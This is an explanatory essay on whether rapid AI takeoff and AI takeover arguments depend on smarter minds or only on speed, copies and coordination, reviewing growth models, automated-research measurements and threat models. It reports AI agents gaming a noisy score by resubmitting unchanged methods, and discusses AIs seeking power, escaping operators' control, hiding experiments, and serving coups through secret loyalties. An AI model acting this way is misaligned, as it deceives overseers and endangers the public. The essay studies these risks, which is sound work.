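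For deception, the best method closed 82 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, but for giving in to mistaken opinions, the figure was only 26 per cent. On every fault, the top method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

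The agents won largely by trying more often. They scored about 150 methods for each fault, whereas the researchers had no chance to test and revise theirs. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. On average, the agents needed 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, which at their usual pace means 20 or more attempts. The experiment doesn't show that a single idea from an agent was better than one from a human. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, and the agents could quickly find out which of their ideas worked.

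These attempts were far from independent. On the problem of giving in to mistaken opinions, 98 per cent of the methods used the same basic technique, taken from an earlier paper. The agents still made progress because they could use the score to keep small improvements and build on them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier project in which nine agents closed 97 per cent of another measurable gap after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

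Agents can also exploit the checker through repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. If a single method's score has a standard deviation of two points, the best of 150 identical submissions will score about five points above the method's average. A large group that relies only on a noisy score can therefore overestimate its progress simply because it makes many attempts, so the hidden test matters more than the size of the scores.

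### When someone has to judge

Most research has no such score, so people have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can make this judgement in AI safety. They asked ten researchers to rate proposals that a model had written, and kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher saw a clear difference. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60 per cent of the time, and none of the others was clearly better than chance.

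More time to think, which a faster machine provides, didn't reliably help. Fable 5 improved from 48 per cent with little reasoning to 60 per cent with the maximum, but it was the only one of the five models Baig and colleagues tested this way that gained from extra reasoning in both versions of the test. The models' choices were also unstable. Showing the same two proposals in the opposite order changed the probability that a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points.

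The test used only 92 pairs, so luck alone can easily move a score by five percentage points. The human standard is also unreliable, since agreement was only 53 per cent before Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss the proposals and set aside the less confident ratings. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models couldn't search the web. The gap between 60 and 77 per cent is therefore uncertain, and models might do better with more help.

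Even a gap of this size matters when there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose a million copies produce 1,024 promising proposals, and a judge looks for the best one in a knockout tournament. The best proposal has to win ten comparisons in a row. A judge who is right 77 per cent of the time would pick it about one time in 14, and a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time would pick it about one time in 165. Tossing a coin would pick it one time in 1,024. In a real tournament the judge's accuracy would vary, since a very good proposal is easier to tell from a bad one than from another good one.

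Adding judges can also make the judging more accurate. If 101 judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, points out that copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers set by training), training methods and data. They therefore tend to share blind spots. If all the copies prefer the wrong proposal for the same reason, a vote among them only makes that proposal look more likely to be right.

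Other tests in the autumn of 2026 found a similar weakness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new tests for its staff to use. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), by the political scientists Hall and Myers, compared models with a leading scholar's published work. The newest models designed better studies, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers researchers later published. The proposals matched the field's broad directions much better than its concrete approaches.

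But judgement involves several abilities, and some are improving quickly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models chose experiments and interpreted the results on a fixed research problem, with the same coding agent running the experiments for every model. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Sherburn estimates that this ratio has doubled about every three months for the best models since December 2025.

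In Sherburn's measure, computing time can replace quality. A researcher who chooses experiments half as well needs twice as much computing time to reach the same score. This works because each experiment gives a result, so a poor choice wastes time but doesn't permanently mislead the researcher. A group with weak judgement and a lot of hardware could run the experiments for both proposals in a pair instead of guessing which is better.

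Speed and numbers can't make up for a lack of quality when the results can't be checked in time. Some safety research tries to predict how future AI systems will behave, and nobody can check those predictions before the systems exist. More copies of an AI agent would produce more predictions and more arguments for each, with no reliable way to choose between them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that researchers who rely on such work could conclude that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them.

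## Which arguments for a rapid takeoff need only speed and copies?

There is a good chance that faster or more numerous researchers could replace better ones in AI development, because on many tasks they can measure whether a new model beats the old one. If AI systems do this research themselves, each improvement may help to produce the next. Arguments for a rapid takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years, usually rely on this loop. In some of these arguments the AI systems think better and better, while in others they only become faster or more numerous. A limit on how well any mind can think would not prevent the second kind of takeoff.

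### An AI that can only build a worse one

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on quality, since each machine is a better designer than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers called the assumption behind it a "proportionality thesis". *Why AI may not foom* quotes his statement that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". If the thesis holds, gains in intelligence compound from one machine to the next.

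Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that a rapid takeoff would not follow if designing intelligence is an N² problem. In that case, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

Suppose designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of work, and a designer of intelligence 1 can do one unit in the time available. A designer of intelligence 2 can do two units, so it can build a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is about 71 per cent of its own intelligence.

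But this contradicts Naam's own story, in which a team of intelligence 1 has just built an AI of intelligence 2, which takes four units of work, not one. An AI with twice the team's ability could do eight units in the same time and build a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. That mind would be 41 per cent smarter than the AI that built it, not 29 per cent less smart. Each generation would still improve on the last, though by a smaller percentage. Branwen gives a simpler reply in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which is that the AI could copy itself and so produce an equally intelligent AI with almost no work.

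Naam's follow-up post has a better model, which his reader Paul Baumbart put into a spreadsheet. It assumes that a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2, and that every generation starts from scratch with the same amount of time. If the difficulty of creating a mind of intelligence N grows as N², successive generations have intelligence 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, never passing 4. If it grows as *e*ᴺ, they never pass about 3.15. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway.

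The ceiling disappears if designers can build on earlier work. With N² difficulty, going from intelligence *N* to *N* + 1 then takes only 2*N* + 1 extra units. A mind of intelligence *N* works *N* times as fast as a mind of intelligence 1, so each step takes about as long as the last and intelligence rises steadily without limit. With exponential difficulty, the second step takes about 1.4 times as long as the first, the third takes 1.8 times as long as the second, and this ratio keeps rising towards 2.7. We can't tell from complexity theory which of these curves describes the design of minds.

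Branwen also objects that Naam holds computation fixed, when an AI could acquire more, and that a takeoff doesn't have to continue for ever to be dangerous. It only has to continue until the AI can escape its operators' control. In the N² version of Naam's model, the AI stops at four times the ability of the team that started the process, which would still give the team reason to worry.

So Naam's argument gives a reason to expect slower gains in quality, but it doesn't apply to what an AI could do by copying itself, since each copy adds a researcher though it is no smarter than the original.

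### More researchers instead of smarter ones

Economists already have a model of how the number of researchers affects progress. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain why technology had not advanced faster as the number of scientists grew. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how recent papers apply it to AI. Toby Ord is a philosopher at Oxford who works on risks to humanity's future. The central equation is

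*Ȧ* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1−β).

In Jones's work *A* is the level of technology. In the AI version it is computational efficiency, or how much research an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and *Ȧ* is how fast *A* is rising. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols describe obstacles:

- λ, which is at most 1, measures how much researchers get in each other's way. If λ = 0.8, doubling their number makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast. If λ = 0.5, it makes progress only 1.41 times as fast.
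- β, which is greater than 0, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth rate by 29 per cent, unless more researchers join.

With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth therefore keeps slowing down. But if AIs do the research, their number depends on their own efficiency. A company with computing power *C* has labour *L* = *CA*, because the same chips can run twice as many AIs when each needs half as much computation. Putting this into the equation gives

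*Ȧ* = δ*C*^λ*A*^(1+λ−β).

If the exponent of *A* is 1, growth is exponential. If it is greater than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β, growth is faster than exponential even on a fixed stock of chips.

Suppose that λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5. After efficiency doubles, maintaining the same percentage growth takes about 1.54 times as many researchers. The doubling provides twice as many, so growth speeds up. If instead λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, maintaining growth takes about three times as many researchers, but the doubling provides only twice as many, so growth slows down. The table shows how long ten doublings take in each case if the first takes a year.

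| Researchers | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs, λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | 10 months | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |
| AIs, λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 | 15 months | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| A fixed human staff, β = 0.5 | 17 months | 23 years | 75 years |

Ten doublings multiply the number of AI researchers by about a thousand, and none of them has to be smarter than the AIs that started. Ord points out that "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name for this than "intelligence explosion". He considers the model a kind of lower bound, because an AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was the better investment.

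The argument therefore holds even if quality has a ceiling. If no AI ever thinks better than the best human researchers, *L* can still grow a thousandfold. Some of that growth could come from speed, if companies used more efficient programs to run each AI faster instead of running more AIs. This should help more than extra copies, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, which pushes λ below 1.

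A ceiling on efficiency would stop the loop. If a human-level researcher needs some minimum amount of computation, then once AIs get close to that minimum, the same chips can't run many more of them, and growth has to come from more chips. Some hardness theorems do concern efficiency. Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices, and the bound that OpenAI proved in November limits how little computation this can take. But engineers can also look for networks that need fewer or smaller multiplications, and nobody has proved a useful minimum for research as a whole.

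The argument also assumes that enough researchers of human quality can keep finding improvements. More copies won't help if the next improvement needs an idea that no such researcher could have. A critic who believes in a low ceiling on quality could challenge the labour explosion on this point, but would have to show that efficiency research reaches that ceiling early.

### Infinity and the length of a generation

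When λ is greater than β, the equation predicts that *A* becomes infinite at a definite date. In the fast case in the table, each doubling takes about 81 per cent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 5.3 years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field takes this literally, since a model can describe part of a process well and fail later. But he shows that the prediction depends on treating research as continuous, when it happens in rounds.

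A round might consist of designing a model, training it, and using it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time". If every round takes at least three months, no more than four can happen in a year, and each adds only a finite amount to *A*. So *A* can't become infinite by any date, however large the gains.

It can still become enormous. If *A* starts at 1 and each round adds *A*², the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, so a three-millionfold increase takes five rounds, or 15 months.

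Suppose round *n* takes time *Tₙ* and adds Δ*Aₙ* to *A*. Ord's Singularity Theorem shows that *A* becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the sum of all the *Tₙ* is finite and the sum of all the Δ*Aₙ* is infinite. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. If the total gain is finite, *A* stays below some limit even after infinitely many rounds.

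Shortening the rounds therefore matters more for reaching infinity than increasing the gains. In one of Ord's examples, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/*n*. Both conditions hold, so *A* becomes infinite. But if the unit is a year and *A* starts at zero, this takes about 101 years, and *A* takes about 18 years and 272 million rounds to reach 20. Because this slow process has a singularity while the one that grew three-millionfold in 15 months doesn't, whether a model has a singularity is a poor guide to how alarming its next few years would be.

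Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985 that uses only speed. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs take over the research behind these doublings. As in Särelä's example, each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Now suppose that engineers need at least three months to design and manufacture a new generation of chips. The first four doublings take 3.75 years and the fifth takes another three months. At the end of year four, when Solomonoff's series would reach infinity, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then grows 16-fold every year, reaching 512 times the starting speed after year five and 8,192 times after year six. This growth is finite but still far faster than any in the history of computing.

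Hutter calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion. If a whole virtual society and its surroundings ran faster and faster, its members would notice only the outside world slowing down. If the extra computing power were used to add members, each would be as intelligent as before, although the society might invent more per year. For people outside, either change could be a rapid takeoff.

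Ord thinks there is likely a minimum generation time. Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model may take seconds, but it improves only a small part of the system. Better training methods take months to develop and test, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. In the takeoff he describes as plausible, growth accelerates while AI shortens each generation, continues at a steady, much higher rate once generations can't get shorter, and finally levels off as it approaches some limit. A ceiling on quality might make growth level off sooner, but it wouldn't by itself prevent the acceleration.

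Ord notes that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and had no further effect, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Where the forecasts start to need better minds

The best-known detailed forecast of a takeoff accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In the forecast, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland divide the takeoff into four stages and estimate how much faster AI research would go at each stage than with humans alone.

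| Stage | What the AI can do | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding of a company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every kind of mental work, much better than the best human | 2,000 times |

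In the scenario, the whole sequence takes less than a year. "Superhuman" in the first two rows requires only the skill of the best people, at higher speed and low cost. The third row is the first that requires better minds. If no mind could do AI research much better than the best human, progress would stall somewhere around the second stage, where a year of ordinary progress would take about two weeks by the scenario's own estimates.

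That would be a rapid takeoff in speed and numbers, though perhaps not in quality. The estimates are judgements, and a critic may reasonably doubt the gains needed to get from 25 to 250. Someone who rejects the last two rows because they think intelligence has a ceiling still has to explain what is wrong with the second row.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has studied what it calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software without needing more chips. The explosion starts with an AI that can do the research as well as people can, which corresponds roughly to the second row of the table. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that such an explosion had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. They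 guessed that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before it reached its limits.

These estimates depend on efficiency, so they can hold even if quality has a ceiling. Even at the lower estimate of the limit, the hardware that runs one AI researcher could run a million. But a year of AI progress normally makes models more capable as well as more efficient. If models stopped becoming more capable, the software explosion would produce a very large and fast workforce but leave the hardest problems unsolved.

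Daniel Eth and Davidson have also considered AIs that shorten their own training. If each generation trained faster than the last, the rounds would get shorter, as Solomonoff imagined. Ord notes that they don't expect this to continue indefinitely, and that training time would presumably reach a minimum.

### How much of the loop is already running?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish three figures, including how much of their own research AI does.

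*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's part in its AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. One copy of Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and another rated the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26 per cent of the work, meaning that it did most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

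The figure relies on Claude's rating of its own contribution, and leading a task doesn't show how much time the AI saved. If Claude had made 26 per cent of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times.

METR tried to measure the pace directly by examining data from Anthropic over 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

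METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

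The rate of progress has also nearly doubled before without much help from automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the new acceleration comes on top of that one. But the earlier acceleration shows that a new research idea can have as large an effect as many AI assistants.

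The speed-up so far seems to come mainly from AI helping human researchers. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers see "signs of life". This is closer to *AI 2027*'s first stage than its second. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the measured pace several months ahead of that scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) He also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as earlier ones, but they may well be harder.

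Some evidence suggests that quality is improving too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude and a human researcher each chose what to do next at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's score against the human rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. A takeoff would therefore probably not depend on speed and copies alone, but someone who doubts that better minds are possible still has to rule out one that does.

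The labour explosion also needs large gains from software, and past progress suggests that these are possible. According to Genewein and colleagues' figures, better programs cut the cost of running AI by more each year than better hardware does. This matters because a million AI researchers could start work on better programs immediately, but might have to wait for factories to build better chips.

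None of these measurements can show that growth will keep accelerating. Ord proves that a singularity depends on the whole future course of the loop, so a few years of data can neither confirm nor rule one out. He also warns that the measurements leave out work that nobody knows how to grade. AI has improved fastest on tasks where a program can check the answers, and it might reach perfect scores on those while remaining worse than people at the work left out. An AI company could rapidly become far more efficient and still lack good judgement about what to build.

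### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

The most serious objection to a labour explosion is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, each has a thousandth as much computing power to test ideas with. Most would be waiting to run experiments, like the scientists whose hypotheses now accumulate faster than their laboratories can test them.

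In the strictest version of the objection, the scarcer input limits progress, and adding more of the other doesn't help. Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies such a model to programming. If researchers spend half their time on other work, and the code is useless without that work, then even instant programming can at most double their useful output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

A less strict bottleneck has the same effect as a smaller λ. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall AI progress, and understands another group's forecasting model to imply about eight times. Anthropic's estimate was around 40 times. Redwood's guess corresponds to λ = 0.43, since 5^0.43 is about 2. The other two correspond to 0.33 and 0.19.

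With β = 0.5, as in the fast case above, all three values are below β. Even on Redwood's guess, each doubling of efficiency would take about 5 per cent longer than the last, and ten doublings would take 12.5 years instead of 4.7. Under this objection, growth could therefore be fast but slowing for a long period, rather than explosive, even if intelligence has no limit.

The best reply is that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If a new method trains a model of the same quality with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind. Computing power for experiments then grows with *A*, just as the number of researchers does. Suppose doubling the researchers alone multiplies progress by 2^0.43, and doubling the experiments alone multiplies it by 2^0.37. Doubling both multiplies it by 2^0.8, which gives the fast case again.

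This works only if small experiments remain informative about large models. Testing whether an idea will improve the largest models may require a very large model, and companies tend to make those as large as their chips allow. How often small experiments predict the results of large ones is an empirical question, and it matters more for a software explosion than any theorem about NP-hard problems.

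Another reply is that AI researchers could need fewer experiments if they chose them better. In Sherburn's test, the best model already did this better than the best human expert. But this reply relies on better judgement, so someone who defends a takeoff from speed and copies alone can use it only up to the level of the best humans' judgement.

The recent evidence favours a weaker bottleneck, though not decisively. If researchers had to work 40 times as fast to double the pace, it would be surprising if AI assistance had nearly doubled it already. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that present trends will lead to an AI that can develop its own successor only "given enough compute", and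 says this outcome isn't inevitable.

If chips turn out to be the limit, the takeoff would go about as fast as companies could build and buy them. At the recent growth rate of about 2.6 times a year, a thousandfold increase in raw computing power would take a little over seven years, which would leave much more time to react than the scenario in *AI 2027* does.

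## Which arguments for an AI takeover need only speed, copies and coordination?

Even if a shortage of chips slowed a takeoff by years, AI workers could eventually outnumber human ones. Whether they could then take control of the world against our will may not depend on genius, since people have usually gained power through numbers, money and organisation. This section assumes that no AI ever thinks better than the best humans, but that AIs can match them, run much faster and exist in huge numbers, to see which arguments for a takeover need anything more.

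### Three hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks whether AIs would succeed if they tried to overthrow humanity, and sets aside whether they would want to. He imagines AIs that can do the intellectual work of a person with a computer and an internet connection but are not fundamentally smarter than humans.

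Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level AI could run many copies of it. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, or several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, over a hundred times the US armed forces and their reserves, and about 6 per cent of all people of working age. Since copies don't sleep, they would work as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees.

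The inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's forecasting report and are very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate and changing nothing else leaves 32 million copies, although he notes that adopting all of her central assumptions would give more copies, not fewer. Li and Bye estimate a similar number, 33 million to 167 million agents, from projected chip supplies. The size of the population is therefore the best-supported part of the argument, provided that AIs reach the human level.

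Next, the copies earn money to buy more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Karnofsky thinks this could produce billions of AIs and a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. If each copy earned $50,000 a year, it would take 2.3 billion copies to match the world's output of roughly $115 trillion. But that many copies would push down the pay for remote work, and at first their income would belong to their owners.

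Finally, the AIs would need computers and territory that people could not shut down, and then enough military strength to win. Karnofsky calls his account of this stage speculative. He takes it seriously mainly because he thinks we should worry if a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet tried to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, and so we should worry about the AIs too.

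No step in this argument requires a superhuman idea, since people have already made fortunes, built up industries, raised armies and overthrown governments. A limit on the quality of thought therefore barely weakens the argument. But the last stage would be doubtful even without such a limit, because doing all of this against opposition is hard, and we can infer little about the outcome from the number of copies.

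### Six premises about power

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a more complete argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In simplified form, they are:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, and that plan with a good understanding of the world (65 per cent).
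2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of them will seek power on a scale that does enormous damage (65 per cent).
5. Some will go on to disempower humanity permanently (40 per cent).
6. This will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

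Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Speed and copies could be enough for the first premise, even though it seems to require quality, because Carlsmith needs the systems to outperform the best humans at only some tasks. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy as examples of these tasks. If a group of AIs finishes an engineering project in a week and the best human team would take a year, the AIs have outperformed that team, even if none of them has a better idea than a human could. Persuading a particular minister is different, because a thousand mediocre speeches may achieve less than one good one.

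A ceiling on quality would weaken the fifth premise more, because people would have a better chance of stopping systems that think no better than humans do. If the ceiling halved the premise's probability from 40 to 20 per cent, the total would fall from about 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent, which is still high enough to take the problem seriously.

Carlsmith also writes that he is "less focused than some" on very rapid progress, recursive self-improvement, or one actor coming to dominate the world. Showing that hard problems would slow self-improvement therefore does little to weaken his argument. A critic would do better to challenge the third and fourth premises, which are about what AI systems will try to do rather than how clever they can be.

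### Staff who never refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Their attempt collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the building where their opponents had gathered. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the protection that such refusals provide. A small group that wants to take over a state has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate. If AI systems can do those jobs, the group needs only AIs that obey it.

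A large staff can protect against a plot because any member might refuse to help or raise the alarm. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, all 100 go along with it 37 per cent of the time. With 1,000 people, that happens about once in 23,000 attempts. A thousand copies of one AI don't decide independently, so if the model is willing to help, nearly all the copies will probably help, and if it is not, nearly all may refuse. Good training could therefore make AI staff a much stronger safeguard than human staff, but bad training could remove the safeguard altogether.

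Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders may openly deploy AIs that are loyal to them personally, someone may give AIs a secret loyalty, or a small group may have sole access to AIs much more capable than anyone else's. The first two require only competent, obedient AI workers. The third depends more on quality, since part of the worry is that AI will surpass top experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. Still, a government facing the equivalent of a million good planners might be at a serious disadvantage even if none of them was brilliant.

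Much of the work in a coup is physical. Present-day software could replace an analyst sooner than a soldier guarding a television station, so this argument depends more on robots and drones than on better minds.

A coup of this kind is not an AI takeover in the strict sense, because humans give the orders. Some people find it the more plausible danger. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, writes that he worries more about some people using AI "to oppress, hurt and kill" others. But the two dangers are connected, because a ruler who has replaced the army and the civil service with AIs has removed the people who could have resisted if the AIs later stopped obeying.

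### Where a better mind matters

In the takeover chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI with six "cognitive superpowers": self-improvement, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. The AI first improves its own intelligence, which gives it the other five, and then uses them to gain control.

The superpowers don't all depend on quality to the same extent. Economic production depends mostly on how much work gets done. Research can also go much faster with more researchers, within the limits that experiments impose. Strategy and manipulation depend more on quality if the argument requires an AI whose plans no human could see through, or one that could persuade almost anybody of almost anything, because no number of ordinary planners or salespeople has ever achieved either.

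Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on quality even more in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, is a shorter version of the case. Bensinger and colleagues first claim that progress won't stop at the human level. They expect it to lead quickly to AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including military ones. As evidence, they cite Go programs, which within a year went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

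If the best humans are already near the limit in strategy or science, that opening claim is false in the fields that matter most, and what happened in Go is a poor guide to them. Part of the book's argument would still hold. Yudkowsky and Soares compare us to Aztec warriors facing Spanish guns for the first time. The Spanish soldiers' advantage came from centuries of work by ordinary inventors, not from better brains. A population of fast, human-level AIs might build a similar lead if it had the time and equipment to test its inventions.

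In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, but this depends on the superintelligence having a better mind. They compare humanity to a beginner playing a strong chess program, who will lose even though nobody can say in advance which moves will do it. If the AIs were only faster and more numerous than humans, the outcome would depend on which side had more hardware, what each side noticed, and who made the first serious mistake.

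Takeover scenarios often include a step that might be beyond any mind, such as an AI designing a new technology that works the first time anyone builds it. This requires predicting how a complicated physical system will behave, and the difficulty of calculating even a band gap suggests that such predictions may often be impossible in practice. The AI would then have to run experiments, which take time, can go wrong and may attract attention. If each experiment has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the plan, ten experiments have an 18 per cent chance of exposing it and a hundred have an 87 per cent chance.

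Limits on computation could rule out the fastest and least visible forms of takeover and give people more chances to respond, though a takeover would still be possible. This seems to be the most useful thing those limits could do for us. The benefit shrinks if people have already put AIs in charge of laboratories, because their experiments would not look suspicious.

The table shows what happens to each argument if hard problems keep all minds close to the level of the best humans.

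| Argument | Form of superintelligence it uses | Effect of strong limits |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: AIs outnumber humans and gain more resources | Collective, helped by speed | Very little |
| Carlsmith: AIs seek power in ways nobody intended | Any form that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | Disempowerment becomes less likely, but the other premises mostly stand |
| Davidson and colleagues: loyal AIs replace the people a coup needs | Collective | Almost none on replacing staff, some on gaining superior weapons and plans |
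| Bostrom: an AI improves itself and gains six superpowers | Mainly quality | Production and much research survive, but unbeatable strategy and manipulation don't |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: humanity would lose to a superintelligence | Mainly quality | Defeat is no longer close to certain, though a technological lead is still possible |

### Objections that don't mention complexity

The arguments from numbers have other weaknesses. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that intelligence matters less for long-term strategy than for short, well-defined tasks. The world is too unpredictable for anyone to plan far ahead, so extra skill at planning soon stops helping. They note that the people who lead countries and large companies are not usually the ones with the highest measured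 intelligence. Barak and Edelman expect AIs to be far better than humans at short tasks such as writing a program. But humans can use AI tools for those tasks, so an AI with long-term plans of its own would have no decisive advantage over people with such tools.

This is a good objection to the idea of an AI that foresees everything. It has less force against Karnofsky's argument, in which the AIs need to plan only as well as a competent general staff and could then outproduce their opponents. Speed can also partly replace foresight, because someone who can reconsider a plan a thousand times a day doesn't have to predict next month correctly. Barak and Edelman's best point against the argument from numbers is that humans would have large numbers of AIs too, but this would help humans only if those AIs took their side.

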